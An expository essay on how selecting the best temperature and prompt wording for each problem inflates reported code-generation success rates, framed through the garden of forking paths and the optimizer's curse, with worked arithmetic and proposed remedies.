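# Garden of forking paths in reported success rates: choosing the best temperature and prompt for each code-generation problem

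## How code-generation success is measured and which settings can be chosen

A code-generating language model takes a description of a programming task and writes a program to carry it out. Researchers measure its success on a benchmark, a fixed set of problems with tests that show whether a program works. They run the model on every problem, run the resulting programs against the tests, and report the percentage of problems solved. That percentage depends on the model and on two choices the evaluator makes: the wording of the prompt and the temperature, a number that controls how random the model's choice of each next piece of text is. A setting is one temperature combined with one wording.

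The best setting differs from problem to problem. An evaluator who has tried many settings can therefore pick, for each problem, the one whose programs passed, and report the resulting success rate, but a user with a new problem has no such results to consult. With settings chosen this way, Codex, an early OpenAI code model, solved 79.27% of the problems in *Piloting Copilot and Codex* (Döderlein, Khelladi and colleagues, 2022), compared with 22.44% at its default setting.

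Choosing the best temperature and prompt for each problem resembles two known statistical errors. The garden of forking paths arises when an analyst runs one analysis but would have run a different one if the data had been different. The winner's curse occurs because the highest of several noisy estimates tends to exceed the true value of the option selected. Whether these errors explain all or only part of the gap depends on how evaluators count successes and which settings they can vary.

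### Benchmark problems and their tests

HumanEval, the benchmark that OpenAI released with Codex, comes from *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* by Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021). One of its problems, in condensed form, looks like this:

```python
def choose_num(x, y):
    """Return the largest even integer in [x, y],
    or -1 if there is none.
    choose_num(12, 15) = 14
    choose_num(13, 12) = -1
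    """
```

The first line is the function signature, which gives the function's name and inputs. Below it is the description, with two examples. The model has to write the rest. The evaluator then runs the finished function on several inputs, and the program passes only if every answer is correct. A program that returns the smallest even number in the range gives 12 for the first example and fails. The tests are called hidden because the model does not receive them with the problem, although HumanEval's tests are public.

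HumanEval has 164 hand-written Python problems, with an average of 7.7 tests each. Other researchers take problems from LeetCode, a website for practising coding interviews. Döderlein and colleagues used 300 of them in six programming languages, and Zhang and Kothari (2025), in *Holistic Evaluation of State-of-the-Art LLMs for Code Generation*, used 944 in five. LiveCodeBench, by Jain, Han and colleagues (2024), collects contest problems from LeetCode and two similar sites and records their release dates, so that an evaluator can limit a test to problems newer than the model's training data. SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 real issues from open-source Python projects, and the model has to change an existing codebase to fix each issue without breaking anything else.

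How well a pass measures success depends on the quality of the tests. OpenAI stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified scores after an audit described in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026). Engineers reviewed 138 problems that one of its models did not solve consistently, and found serious flaws in the tests or description of 59.4% of them. In one case, the tests import a function called `get_annotation`, which the description never mentions, so many valid fixes fail. A model passes such a problem either by remembering the name or by choosing it by luck.

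### How temperature changes what the model writes

A language model writes one token at a time, a token being a word or a fragment of one. At each step it computes a score for every token it could write next. A formula called the softmax then converts the scores into probabilities, as Wu, Mirhoseini and Tambe (2025), in *On the Role of Temperature Sampling in Test-Time Scaling*, set out. If token i has score zᵢ and the temperature is T, its probability is

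pᵢ = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

where the sum runs over all the candidate tokens. Suppose that the model has just written `return` and that only three tokens are in play, with scores of 2, 1 and 0.

| Next token | Score | Probability at T = 1.0 | Probability at T = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| `y` | 2 | 66.5% | 99.3% |
| `x` | 1 | 24.5% | 0.7% |
| `-1` | 0 | 9.0% | under 0.01% |

Dividing the scores by a temperature of 0.2 multiplies them by five, which widens the gaps between them. If the top two scores differ by 1, the most likely token is 2.7 times as probable as the second most likely at temperature 1.0 and 148 times as probable at 0.2. At temperature 0 the formula would divide by zero, so by convention the model takes the top-scoring token every time.

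These differences compound over a whole program. If a program had 20 steps as uncertain as this one, the model would choose the most likely token at all 20 steps 87% of the time at temperature 0.2, and about 0.03% of the time at 1.0. The effect is less extreme in real code, since at many steps only one token makes sense. Still, a hundred programs sampled at a low temperature are largely copies of each other, unlike a hundred sampled at a high temperature.

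A related parameter, top-p, cuts off the unlikely tokens before the draw. Experimenters usually fix it and vary only the temperature.

Users cannot always choose the temperature. GitHub did not disclose the temperature it used for Copilot, its coding assistant built on Codex, while Codex itself accepted any value that a programmer sent with the request. Users of several leading models have since lost the option. According to an error message quoted in a post in *GPT-5 models*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, a GPT-5 model accepts only a temperature of 1. OpenRouter, a service that relays requests to many companies' models, lists temperature among the parameters that have no effect on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7.

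Users of the newest models can set how much reasoning the model does before it answers. OpenAI's developer guide for GPT-6.1 Sol lists five effort levels, from low to max, and Anthropic's *What’s new in Claude Opus 5.5* describes a similar parameter. Anyone who runs a model with downloadable weights, as Wu and colleagues did with Alibaba's Qwen3, can still adjust the temperature. An evaluator who tried every effort level on every problem and kept the best would face the same difficulty as one who tried every temperature.

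### What counts as a prompt variation

A prompt variation is a change to the text the model receives that applies the same rule to every problem, such as deleting the examples. Rewriting a single problem by hand until the model solves it does not count.

Döderlein and colleagues built 18 variations for HumanEval. Most alter the description by removing it altogether, removing only the examples, translating it into French, deleting between 20% and 80% of its least informative words, or appending a phrase such as "Write a quick algorithm to solve this problem." Two alter the signature by replacing the function's name, or its name and arguments, with random characters. The others add material unrelated to the task at the top of the file, such as a line naming the creator of Python as the author.

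Some of these changes remove information that the model needs, so a worse result is expected. Others should make no difference to a competent programmer but can still change the outcome. Copilot wrote the faulty program that returns the smallest even number when given the original `choose_num` prompt. It wrote a correct program when the "quick algorithm" sentence was added, but failed again when the examples were also removed.

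With only one program per prompt, this result could be due to chance rather than the wording. If Copilot solved this problem half the time under any wording, two runs of the same prompt would disagree half the time. Separating the effect of wording from chance requires many programs per prompt.

### pass@k and its estimator

Because the output is random, a model can solve a problem on one attempt and fail on the next, and a user may be willing to look at several attempts. Chen and colleagues therefore score models by pass@k, the probability that at least one of k generated programs passes all of a problem's tests, averaged over problems.

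Take one problem at one setting, and let p be the probability that a single program passes. If the programs are independent draws, all k of them fail with probability (1 − p)ᵏ, so

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

Chen and colleagues print three HumanEval problems for which the probability p that a Codex program is correct was 0.9, 0.17 and 0.005. With one program per problem, Codex would solve 36% of them on average. With 100 programs per problem, it is practically certain to solve the first two and has a 39% chance of solving the third, which raises the average to 80%. Over the full benchmark, Codex solved 28.8% of problems with one program and 70.2% with 100.

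Because p is unknown, the evaluator estimates pass@k from n generated programs, of which c pass. Simply replacing p with c/n gives an estimate that is too low on average when k is above 1. Pass@k rises more and more slowly as p grows, so overestimating p raises the result less than underestimating it by the same amount lowers it.

Counting gives an estimator without that bias. Write C(n, k) for the number of ways to pick k programs out of n. Of these groups, C(n − c, k) contain only failures. The share of groups with at least one success is therefore

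1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

This estimate is right on average. Any group fixed before the model runs consists of k independent draws, so the chance that they all fail is exactly (1 − p)ᵏ. The expected share of all-failure groups is therefore also (1 − p)ᵏ, because the expected value of an average is the average of the expected values, even when the groups overlap. Chen and colleagues prove the same result by writing out the binomial sum. When fewer than k programs fail, no all-failure group exists and the estimate is 1.

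Suppose three of ten programs pass. For k = 1, the estimate is 1 − 7/10 = 0.3, the plain pass rate. For k = 5, C(7, 5) = 21 of the C(10, 5) = 252 possible groups of five contain only failures, so the estimate is 1 − 21/252, or about 0.917. The obvious method would give 1 − 0.7⁵, or about 0.832.

An unbiased estimate can still be far from the true value in a single case. If p is 0.3, at most one of ten programs will pass about 15% of the time, and at least five will pass another 15% of the time. Chen and colleagues generated 200 programs per problem to reduce this noise. Döderlein and colleagues generated 100 on HumanEval but only one on LeetCode, which limits how many programs a researcher can submit. Their estimate for each LeetCode problem is therefore either 0 or 1.

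A high pass@k is useful only to someone who can recognise the program that works. Chen and colleagues describe the metric as a choice made by an "oracle" that knows the tests in advance. In their experiments, a version of Codex with extra training solved 37.7% of HumanEval problems with one program per problem. When they generated 100 programs per problem and used the tests to pick one, it solved 77.5%. When they instead picked the program whose tokens had the highest average log-probability under the model, which requires no tests, it solved 44.5%.

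### Why the best temperature depends on k

A high pass@1 requires the model's typical program to be right, and a low temperature keeps samples close to the most likely program. For pass@100 the typical program hardly matters, since one correct program in a hundred is enough. Problems on which the model makes the same mistake every time lower pass@100.

A hypothetical example with two problems shows how raising the temperature can lower pass@1 but raise pass@100. At a low temperature, the model always solves the first problem and never the second, so pass@1 and pass@100 are both 50%. At a higher temperature, it solves the first 60% of the time and the second 5% of the time, so pass@1 drops to 32.5% but pass@100 rises above 99%.

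Chen and colleagues found this pattern in a Codex model with 679 million parameters, for which the best temperature was 0.2 at k = 1 and 0.8 at k = 100. They then reported each score at its own best temperature. For the same reason, Zhang and Kothari fixed the temperature at 0.1 in a study that allowed one attempt per problem. The pattern does not always hold, however, as Wu and colleagues found that the average success rate of one Qwen3 model barely changed with temperature.

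### Choosing before or after the results

The scores of the 2021 and 2022 models are out of date as a measure of what AI can do. In November 2026, Claude Opus 5.5 scored 67.3% on Pigott's *ExpertCrowd-SWE* (2026), the best result among seven newer models. The benchmark has 100 tasks in large, unfamiliar codebases, which Pigott selected because they were hard for current models. The early experiments still matter here because they varied temperature and prompt wording together for each problem.

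The setting used to measure a success rate can be chosen before or after seeing the results. A company that ships a coding tool has to choose beforehand, because it can't know which problems its users will bring. An evaluator can do the same and report whatever comes out, or can run every setting first (the original HumanEval prompt and its 18 variations, at six temperatures, make 114 settings) and then keep the best one for each problem. The second approach uses the same programs to pick the setting and to score it, so the estimator's guarantee, which holds for a setting fixed in advance, no longer applies. Some of the chosen settings will really suit their problems, but others will have scored best by chance. Even when the advantage is real, users benefit only if they know which setting a problem needs before any tests are run.

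## The statistical account and whether its conditions hold when inputs are chosen

The statisticians Andrew Gelman and Eric Loken described the garden of forking paths to explain why so many published findings in psychology disappear when someone repeats the experiment. Those findings rested on p-values. A p-value is the probability of a result at least as extreme as the observed one if only chance is at work. Researchers conventionally call a result statistically significant when p is below 0.05, so a researcher who studies an effect that does not exist should get a significant result no more than one time in 20.

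That guarantee fails if the researcher runs many tests and reports the best one. Gelman and Loken (2013) argued in *The garden of forking paths* that it can also fail when the researcher runs only one test.

### One test and many potential tests

Gelman and Loken compare four procedures. In their notation, y is the data, T is the test, and φ stands for all the choices that go into the test, such as which participants to exclude, how to code their answers and which groups to compare.

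| What the researcher does | Notation |
|---|---|
| Runs the only test available | T(y) |
| Runs one test, with the choices fixed in advance | T(y; φ) |
| Runs one test, with choices that depend on the data | T(y; φ(y)) |
| Runs many tests and reports the best | T(y; φ_best(y)) |

Fishing, or p-hacking, usually means running many tests and reporting the best. Gelman and Loken think few researchers do this, but many let the data shape the choices behind a single test. When criticized for this, they tend to hear an accusation of fishing and answer, truthfully, that they ran only one test. But that does not show they would have run the same test on different data.

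One of the examples is a 2013 study by the psychologists Alec Beall and Jessica Tracy, which reported that women at peak fertility were three times more likely to wear red or pink than women at other points in the menstrual cycle. Beall and Tracy counted red and pink together, but a pattern in pink alone would also have fitted their theory, which covered shades of red. They compared days 6 to 14 of the cycle with all the other days. Another study in the same journal that year, on the menstrual cycle and voting, compared days 7 to 14 with days 17 to 25 and dropped the rest. If many women had worn red in the first few days of the cycle, Beall and Tracy could have used this second rule and cited the voting study as a precedent.

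Beall and Tracy replied that they had set out to test one specific hypothesis, and Gelman and Loken believe them. But a single scientific hypothesis corresponds to many possible statistical tests, and the data influence which one seems natural to run.

### Why a p-value depends on data that nobody collected

Another hypothetical example from Gelman and Loken makes the resulting error easy to calculate. A researcher expects Democrats and Republicans to perform differently on a maths test depending on whether the questions are about health care or the military. Suppose no such effect exists. The researcher looks at the data, sees a stronger pattern among men than among women, and tests for the effect only among men. The researcher can justify this by saying that men might be more ideological. If the pattern had been stronger among women, the explanation would have been that women are more sensitive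 to context.

Each of the two possible tests has a 5% chance of a false positive. The researcher always tests the more promising group, so they get a false positive whenever either group would have produced one. The chance of that is 1 − 0.95² = 9.75%, the same as for a colleague who tests both groups and reports the better result. With ten groups, it would be 40%. If the researcher had decided beforehand to test the men, the same p-value from the same data would be valid.

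In *The Statistical Crisis in Science* (2014), a shorter version for the magazine American Scientist, Gelman and Loken again describe a single data-dependent test as having the effect of deliberate fishing. They argue that anyone who relies on a p-value has to accept questions about what they would have done with other data, because a p-value is the share of imaginary repetitions in which chance would do as well as the observed result. They had conceded in the earlier version that criticising people on these grounds might seem unfair. Gelman later objected on the same grounds to an American Statistical Association statement on p-values that asked researchers to disclose how many analyses they had run, because a researcher could truthfully answer "one" and still have an invalid p-value.

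The damage is greatest where effects are small, samples are small and measurements are noisy. Gelman and Loken give the example of the psychologists Brian Nosek, Jeffrey Spies and Matt Motyl, who had found a large, significant relationship between political extremism and seeing shades of grey as closer to black or white. Before publishing, they repeated the study with a large new sample and an analysis fixed in advance. They estimated that the second study had a 99% chance of reaching significance, but its p-value was 0.59.

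### From oil leases to the optimizer's curse

The winner's curse began as an explanation for disappointing returns in the oil industry. Thaler (1988) credits its first discussion in print to Capen, Clapp and Campbell, three engineers at the oil company Atlantic Richfield. According to AAPG Explorer, their 1971 article also introduced the term. Oil companies bid for the right to drill on tracts of land without knowing how much oil lay underneath. Each company made its own estimate, and the company with the highest estimate usually bid the most. Even if a company's estimates were right on average across all tracts, they were too high for the tracts it won, because it tended to win the ones it had overvalued. *On Competitive Bidding* presents a mathematical model that supports this hypothesis and extends it well beyond oil leases.

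Thaler suggests a classroom demonstration in which a teacher auctions a jar of coins. The average bid will probably be well below the value of the coins because people dislike risk, but the winning bid will probably be above it.

The same thing happens to a single decision-maker with no rivals. James Smith and Robert Winkler called this the optimizer's curse in a 2006 article, whose argument Ben-Haim (2019), in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer’s Curse*, sets out in a few lines. Suppose that each option i has a true value μ(i) and an estimate V(i) that is right on average. Let b be the option that is truly best and s the one with the highest estimate, which the decision-maker selects. Then

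V(s) − μ(s) ≥ V(s) − μ(b) ≥ V(b) − μ(b)

The first inequality holds because no option has a higher true value than b, and the second because no option has a higher estimate than s. The last expression is zero on average, since b was fixed before anyone made an estimate. The first expression, the amount by which the selected option's estimate exceeds its true value, is therefore zero or more on average. The middle expression gives the stronger result that the highest estimate is, on average, at least as high as the true value of the best option, so it can exceed what even a perfectly informed chooser would get.

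Smith and Winkler also calculated the average error when all the options are equally good and the estimates have independent, normally distributed errors. The selected estimate is too high by 0.56 standard deviations with two options, 0.85 with three and 1.54 with ten. Errors shared by all the estimates do less harm, because they raise or lower every estimate together and do not affect which option is selected.

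Real differences between the options reduce the bias, though more slowly than Smith and Winkler first thought. Their *Correction to: "The Optimizer's Curse"* (2007) replaced figures that a faulty simulation had produced. With three options whose true values are one standard deviation apart, the decision-maker picks the best one 73% of the time, but the estimate is still too high by an average of 0.54 standard deviations, compared with 0.22 in the original article. When the true values are three standard deviations apart, the bias falls to 0.07. An evaluator can therefore make mostly good choices and still report a figure that is clearly too high.

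Choosing a setting for each benchmark problem involves many such decisions, followed by an average. *Evaluation of multilevel decision trees* (Rogard, Gelman and Lu, 2005) analyses this structure with an example from education. One method of teaching mathematics works better in some school districts, and a second works better in the rest. A planner wants to know what the national average score would be if every district used its better method. Rogard and colleagues show that the obvious estimate, which takes the higher observed average in each district and averages these over districts, is too high.

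In this analogy, the districts are problems and the teaching methods are settings. The planner's estimate corresponds to the reported per-problem best, which is the average of the highest observed success rates. The quantity the planner wants corresponds to the true per-problem best, which is the average of the highest true success probabilities. Averaging over more districts or problems does not cancel the errors, because the expected error in each one is upward.

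Gelman (2026) points out in *The optimizer's curse* that if all the estimates are equally reliable, the planner can do no better than to pick the method with the higher score in each district. The mistake is to use the same scores to predict how well the plan will work.

The comparison with schools is limited because a benchmark problem needs solving only once. A district that learns which method suits it can use that method again next year, but by the time an evaluator learns which setting suits a problem, a working program already exists.

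### An invalid inference and an inflated estimate

Forking paths concern whether an inference is valid, while the winner's curse concerns the size of an estimate. The two often occur together, but either can occur without the other.

Suppose an evaluator compares prompts A and B, sees which did better, and then runs a one-sided test in that direction. The measured difference, A minus B, is still right on average, because the evaluator would have reported it whichever prompt did better. But the false-positive rate is 10% instead of 5%, because the evaluator would have tested the opposite direction if the other prompt had done better.

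Suppose an evaluator announces in advance that she will run all 114 combinations of temperature and wording on every problem and report the highest success rate for each. This plan does not depend on the data, and a statistician could calculate a valid p-value by working out how high the best of 114 success rates tends to be by chance. But the reported average still overestimates what the chosen settings would achieve if she ran them again.

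Reports of benchmark success rates often contain no significance test. When a report gives only a percentage, the winner's curse describes the problem more directly than the garden of forking paths does. The part of Gelman and Loken's argument that still applies is the question of what the evaluator would have done if different programs had passed.

### Choosing a setting by its results

Both accounts require that the choice depend on the outcomes, and an evaluator who keeps the best setting for each problem meets this condition. How much the outcomes influence the choice depends on the kind of score. An evaluator who runs every problem at the default setting makes no choice. One who looks for the best single temperature for a whole benchmark, as Chen and colleagues did, makes one choice from a handful of options, based on the results of 164 problems, so luck can have little effect. Choosing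 separately for each problem means making 164 choices, each based on the results of one problem. A selector, a rule that picks the setting from the problem's text alone, would not use the results for that problem.

The statistical account also requires the observed success rates to be noisy. If each program generated under a setting solves the problem with probability p, the observed success rate over n programs has a standard deviation of √(p(1 − p)/n). When p is one half, that is 50 percentage points for a single program and 5 points for 100 programs. The noise is therefore much larger in the single-program LeetCode results of Döderlein and colleagues than in their HumanEval results.

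At temperature 0, a model should write the same program every time it receives the same prompt. Rerunning the chosen wording would therefore produce another pass, so the winner's curse does not apply to that wording on that problem. But the wording may have worked for a reason specific to that problem, and so may not help on the next. The single pass is noiseless as a measure of how the wording performs on this problem, but noisy as a measure of how well wordings chosen this way perform on similar problems.

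The remaining condition is that someone reads the selected number as an estimate of something beyond the experiment. The 79.27% for Codex needs no correction as a record of the highest success rates observed in one study. But the winner's curse applies when a reader takes it as the rate Codex would reach if someone reran the chosen settings on the same problems. Taking it as the rate a programmer could reach by tuning the settings is a bolder inference, since the programmer would also have to know which setting suits a new problem.

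Gelman and Loken anticipated a similar defence from psychologists. A researcher might admit that different data would have led to a different analysis, but argue that a paper should report what its authors found. They have some sympathy with this, but hold that the researcher must then give up the claim of statistical significance. Similarly, an evaluator can report the maximum as long as they don't suggest that users can expect it.

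### Rewording a prompt until the program passes

An evaluator can run a full grid of settings, take the best result for each problem, and disclose having done so. Gelman and Loken write this procedure as T(y; φ_best(y)) and call it fishing when a researcher hides it. If the paper states how many settings and how many programs the evaluator used, a reader can estimate how much of the result is luck.

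An evaluator might have no grid and no plan to search. She first runs each problem once with the original prompt. When a program fails, she reads it, decides the prompt was unclear, rewords the prompt and tries again. Once a program passes, she records a success and moves on.

The `choose_num` problem asks for the largest even number in a range. If the model returns the smallest even number, she stresses the word "largest". If it had mishandled an empty range, she would have rewritten the sentence about returning −1. If the first program had passed, she would have changed nothing, even though the prompt would have been just as unclear. Each change is a reasonable response to the program she sees, but a different program would have led to a different change.

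This is close to Gelman and Loken's case of a single test whose form depends on the data. It differs in that she knows she has run the model several times on some problems. But she does not think of herself as searching, and her records contain one prompt and one passing program per problem.

Suppose the model solves a problem 20% of the time however the prompt is worded. If the evaluator allows up to ten attempts, she will record a success with probability 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or 89%. She has measured pass@10 and reported it as pass@1. A reader cannot correct for this without knowing how many attempts she was prepared to make, and she may not have set a limit. Lucky successes also stay in the results, because she never retries a problem that the model solved on the first attempt.

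Psychologists face a similar problem when they design experiments. *The worst of both worlds* (Hullman, Kapoor and colleagues, 2022) describes researchers who adjust a study's instructions and materials after each pilot run and may drift towards a design that exaggerates the effect. The paper calls this a form of "procedural overfitting".

Vaccaro (2026), in *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents*, extends the argument to language models that stand in for human participants in behavioural experiments. A researcher can adjust the prompt wording, temperature and retry rules until the desired result appears, and each attempt takes seconds and costs pennies. Vaccaro ran 2,430 versions of an experiment on anchoring, the tendency of an irrelevant number to pull a person's estimate towards it. The versions differed in the model, the system prompt, the question and other details. Depending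 on the version, the models showed strong anchoring, none, or the reverse.

Vaccaro considers ordinary benchmarks safer because their test sets and metrics are fixed. This protects code-generation results only partly. HumanEval fixes the problems and the tests, but an evaluator who changes the temperature or rewords the prompt for each problem regains much of the freedom that the fixed test set removed.

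### A new prompt produces a new program

The comparison with forking paths has a serious weakness. Beall and Tracy's choices about days and colours affected only their analysis, not the shirts the women wore. A new prompt changes the data, since the model writes a different program in response. In this respect, choosing a prompt is more like choosing a drug for a patient than choosing a statistical test, and the right drug can cure the patient. Vaccaro also describes prompt wording as an experimental treatment.

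Some rewordings should produce real gains. Adding the missing name `get_annotation` to the description of that SWE-bench Verified problem would turn a near-certain failure into a task that a capable model could complete every time. An evaluator who found this wording by revising the prompt after a failure would have chosen it because of the outcome, but repeated runs would still confirm the gain.

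Gelman and Loken say explicitly that the scientific claims they criticised may be true too, and that only the evidence is weaker than it appears. However, their calculation of the false-positive rate assumes that there is no effect, so any difference found in the data is noise. This assumption suits prompts that remove the examples or the whole description poorly, because those changes plainly affect what the model can do.

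The optimizer's curse does not depend on that assumption, because its proof allows the options to differ by any amount. In the schools example of Rogard and colleagues, the better teaching method varies from district to district. The optimizer's curse is therefore a more suitable model for a choice of settings, though it does not determine how much of the gain is real.

Neither account covers the value of knowing which setting to use. If an evaluator generated a million programs for every problem at every setting, the observed success rates would be almost exactly right and the winner's curse would nearly disappear. The true score from using the best setting for each problem could still be far above the default score, but a user who doesn't know which setting suits their problem would get none of that advantage.

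### Which remedies suit a success rate

Rubin (2017), in *An Evaluation of Four Solutions to the Forking Paths Problem*, divides forking paths into two kinds. Result-neutral rules depend on a feature of the data other than the result, such as a rule to transform the scores if their distribution is lopsided. Under result-biased rules, the researcher keeps testing until a result is significant. Rewording the prompt until a program passes is result-biased. So is taking the best setting from a grid, although the grid at least has a known size.

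Rubin argues that result-neutral rules are harmful too. In his example, three such rules create eight possible tests and raise the false-positive rate from 5% to 33.66%, which is 1 − 0.95⁸, the chance that at least one of eight independent tests gives a false positive. But a researcher who follows the rules runs only one of the eight tests on any set of data. If the lopsidedness of the scores is unrelated to which test would be significant, the rate stays at 5%. It reaches 33.66% only if the rules always lead to a significant test when there is one. Rubin's figure therefore overstates the danger of neutral rules, but it is correct for someone who picks the test by its result, as an evaluator does with settings when keeping the best one for each problem.

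Rubin then assesses four remedies, all designed for significance tests. For result-neutral rules, he prefers lowering the significance threshold to allow for the number of possible tests. He considers this impossible for p-hacking, because nobody knows how many tests the researcher would have run before stopping. A success rate has no threshold to lower, so the nearest equivalent is to estimate the bias and subtract it. Rogard and colleagues did this by putting the estimated difference between the two options and the estimated noise into a formula for the expected bias, a method they call a parametric bootstrap. This correction has the same limit as Rubin's remedy, because an evaluator can make it for a grid of 114 settings but not for an unrecorded series of rewordings.

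Preregistration, which means publishing a plan before collecting data, works against p-hacking in Rubin's view, but not against result-neutral rules, since a researcher can preregister the rule itself. For a success rate, preregistration helps if the plan names the setting. A researcher could honestly preregister a plan to take the best of 114 settings on each problem, and the bias would be unchanged. Vaccaro's preregistration template asks for the full text of every prompt, the temperature, the limit on retries and the number of prompts tried during development. The last two items would show whether an evaluator had kept rewording the prompt until the program passed.

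Rubin's third remedy, sensitivity analysis, means reporting the results of the analyses that the researcher could have chosen but didn't. He finds it useful for exposing p-hacking. It is easy to apply to code generation, where the evaluator can publish the success rate of every setting on every problem alongside the maxima. In *Forking paths come from choices in data processing*, Gelman recommends a similar approach to forking paths in general, which is to present all relevant comparisons and, ideally, combine them in a multilevel model.

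In such a model, the estimate for one setting on one problem is a weighted average of the success rate observed there and the setting's average over all problems. The less data there is for the problem, the more weight goes to the overall average. A setting whose only program for a problem passed would no longer get an estimated success rate of 100% on that problem. Rogard and colleagues tested a model of this type on simulated data, with 20 districts and three observations for each teaching method in each district. Both this model and the bootstrap gave less biased estimates than the plain maximum.

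The last remedy Rubin lists is to replace error rates over imaginary repetitions with Bayesian methods or a looser reading of p-values. This addresses Gelman and Loken's complaint about p-values, but it does not by itself correct an inflated success rate, because the proof of the optimizer's curse involves no significance test. A Bayesian estimate removes the bias if it starts from realistic assumptions about how much the options differ. Ben-Haim asks where those assumptions should come from. On a benchmark, the other problems can partly inform them, and the multilevel model uses the other problems for this purpose.

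Gelman and Loken suggest a remedy that is not among Rubin's four, which is to repeat the study on new data with every choice fixed, as Nosek, Spies and Motyl did. In psychology this can require recruiting hundreds of people, but a code evaluator only has to run the model again. Scoring only new programs generated at the chosen settings gives an unbiased estimate of the success rate for these settings on these problems, without a statistical model. To find out what a user would gain, the evaluator must also apply the rule for choosing settings to problems whose test results were not used to make the rule.

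## The arithmetic of taking the best setting for each problem

Suppose an evaluator runs a benchmark of N problems under m settings. Let p(i, j) be the true probability that a program generated for problem i under setting j passes the tests. The evaluator can't observe this probability directly, so they generate n programs and record the fraction that pass, p̂(i, j). This estimate equals p(i, j) on average but varies from run to run.

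### Four scores in a fixed order

| Score | Formula |
|---|---|
| Default score | average over i of p(i, default) |
| Best single-setting score | maximum over j of [average over i of p(i, j)] |
| True per-problem best | average over i of [maximum over j of p(i, j)] |
| Reported per-problem best | average over i of [maximum over j of p̂(i, j)] |

Each score is at least as high as the one above it. For the reported per-problem best, this holds only for the expected value, so a single experiment can give a lower score by chance.

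The best single-setting score can't be below the default score, because the default is one of the m settings.

Let s be the setting with the highest average. On every problem i, p(i, s) is at most the maximum of p(i, j) over all settings j. Averaging both sides over the problems shows that the best single-setting score is at most the true per-problem best. The two scores are equal only if s is the best setting, or tied for best, on every problem.

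The last step applies the optimizer's curse to each problem. The highest observed success rate is at least the observed rate of the truly best setting, which on average equals that setting's true rate. The expected maximum is therefore at least the highest true probability, and the same holds after averaging over problems. Berman, Zhang and Zhao (2026), in *Valuing Winners*, get the same result from Jensen's inequality, because the maximum is a convex function. Rogard and colleagues add that the excess is strictly positive whenever the estimates overlap, meaning that a worse option sometimes has a higher estimate than the best one.

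The three scores differ in when the evaluator takes the maximum over settings, and taking it earlier gives a higher score. For the best single-setting score, the evaluator takes it after averaging over runs and problems. For the true per-problem best, it comes after averaging over runs but before averaging over problems. For the reported per-problem best, it comes before the noise has averaged out.

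There are three gaps between the four scores:

- The tuning gap separates the default score from the best single-setting score. Any user can have this gain by changing the default once.
- The selector gap separates the best single-setting score from the true per-problem best. It comes from real differences between problems, but only someone who can tell which setting a new problem needs can exploit it.
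- The chance gap separates the true per-problem best from the reported one, and nobody can exploit it.

Döderlein and colleagues found that Codex's best single setting on HumanEval scored 52.67%, 26.6 points below the reported per-problem best of 79.27%. We can't tell how much of that difference is the selector gap and how much is the chance gap without knowing the true per-problem best.

The ordering also holds for pass@k. Chen and colleagues' estimator is unbiased for any single setting, so the same proof works with 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ in place of p.

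### When every setting is equally good

Suppose that every setting solves every problem with a probability of 30%. Temperature and prompt wording then make no difference. The default score, the best single-setting score and the true per-problem best are all 30%, and any measured score above that is due to luck.

When the evaluator tries ten settings with one program each, the best observed rate on a problem is 100% if any program passes and 0% otherwise. Each program fails with probability 0.7, so all ten fail with probability 0.7¹⁰, or 2.8%. The reported per-problem best therefore averages 1 − 0.7¹⁰, about 97%.

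More programs per setting reduce the excess, but slowly:

| Programs per setting | Reported best, 10 settings | Reported best, 114 settings |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 97% | nearly 100% |
| 10 | 53% | 69% |
| 100 | 37% | 42% |
| 1,000 | 32% | 34% |

With 100 programs per setting, each observed rate has a standard deviation of √(0.3 × 0.7 / 100), or 4.6 percentage points. On average, the highest of ten such rates exceeds the true value by about 1.54 standard deviations, or about 7 points, and the highest of 114 exceeds it by about 2.55, or about 12 points. The noise falls with the square root of the number of programs, so halving the excess takes four times as many programs. Reducing it to one point with 114 settings would take about 14,000 programs per setting, or 1.6 million per problem.

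These figures assume that the programs are independent draws, both within a setting and across settings. An example from Smith and Winkler, which Ben-Haim reproduces, shows how much independence matters. Two equally good options each have an estimate that is equally likely to be high or low. At least one estimate is high 75% of the time if the two are independent, but only 50% of the time if they always move together, in which case choosing the higher one adds no bias.

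Separate calls to a model should normally be independent, even if the programs they produce look alike. A hundred nearly identical programs at a low temperature can be a hundred independent draws from a distribution that puts most of its probability on one text. But if an evaluator reused the same random seed for every setting, the results could be positively correlated across settings, which would probably make the chance gap smaller than in the table.

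The figures also assume that all problems are equally hard. Suppose instead that the model always solves 30% of the problems and never solves the rest, whatever the setting. The average is still 30%, but choosing the best setting for each problem can't raise it, so the chance gap is zero. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) separates prediction noise, which comes from generating different answers to the same question, from data noise, which comes from drawing one set of questions rather than another. For a pass-or-fail score with an average of 30%, the two variances add up to 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21. This is all prediction noise if every problem has a 30% chance of being solved, and all data noise if the model either always or never solves each problem. Only prediction noise contributes to the chance gap, so two benchmarks with the same average score can have very different chance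 gaps.

### When the settings really differ

Now suppose there are two settings, A and B. Half the problems have a 60% chance of being solved under A and 20% under B, and for the other half the figures are reversed. Either setting scores 40% when used for every problem. Using the truly better setting for each problem scores 60%, so the selector gap is 20 points.

A selector that picks the right setting with probability a scores

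0.6a + 0.2(1 − a) = 0.2 + 0.4a

A selector that is right three times in four scores 50%, which achieves half of the available gain. One that is right half the time scores 40%, the same as using A for every problem, and a less accurate selector scores lower than that.

A selector has to be more accurate to be worth using when one kind of problem is more common. If 80% of the problems suit A, using A throughout scores 0.8 × 60% + 0.2 × 20% = 52%, and the selector gap shrinks to 8 points. "Always choose A" is already right 80% of the time, so a selector that is equally accurate on both kinds of problem has to be right more than 80% of the time to improve the score. A selector with 75% accuracy would lower the score to 50%.

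All three gaps appear when the earlier even split also includes a default setting that solves every problem 30% of the time. The default score is 30%, the best single-setting score is 40%, and the true per-problem best is 60%. With one program from each of the three settings, the reported per-problem best is 1 − 0.7 × 0.4 × 0.8, or about 78%. With ten programs from each, it is about 61%. The inflation from luck shrinks much faster here than when all the settings are equal, because a setting that is 30 points worse rarely scores higher than the best one.

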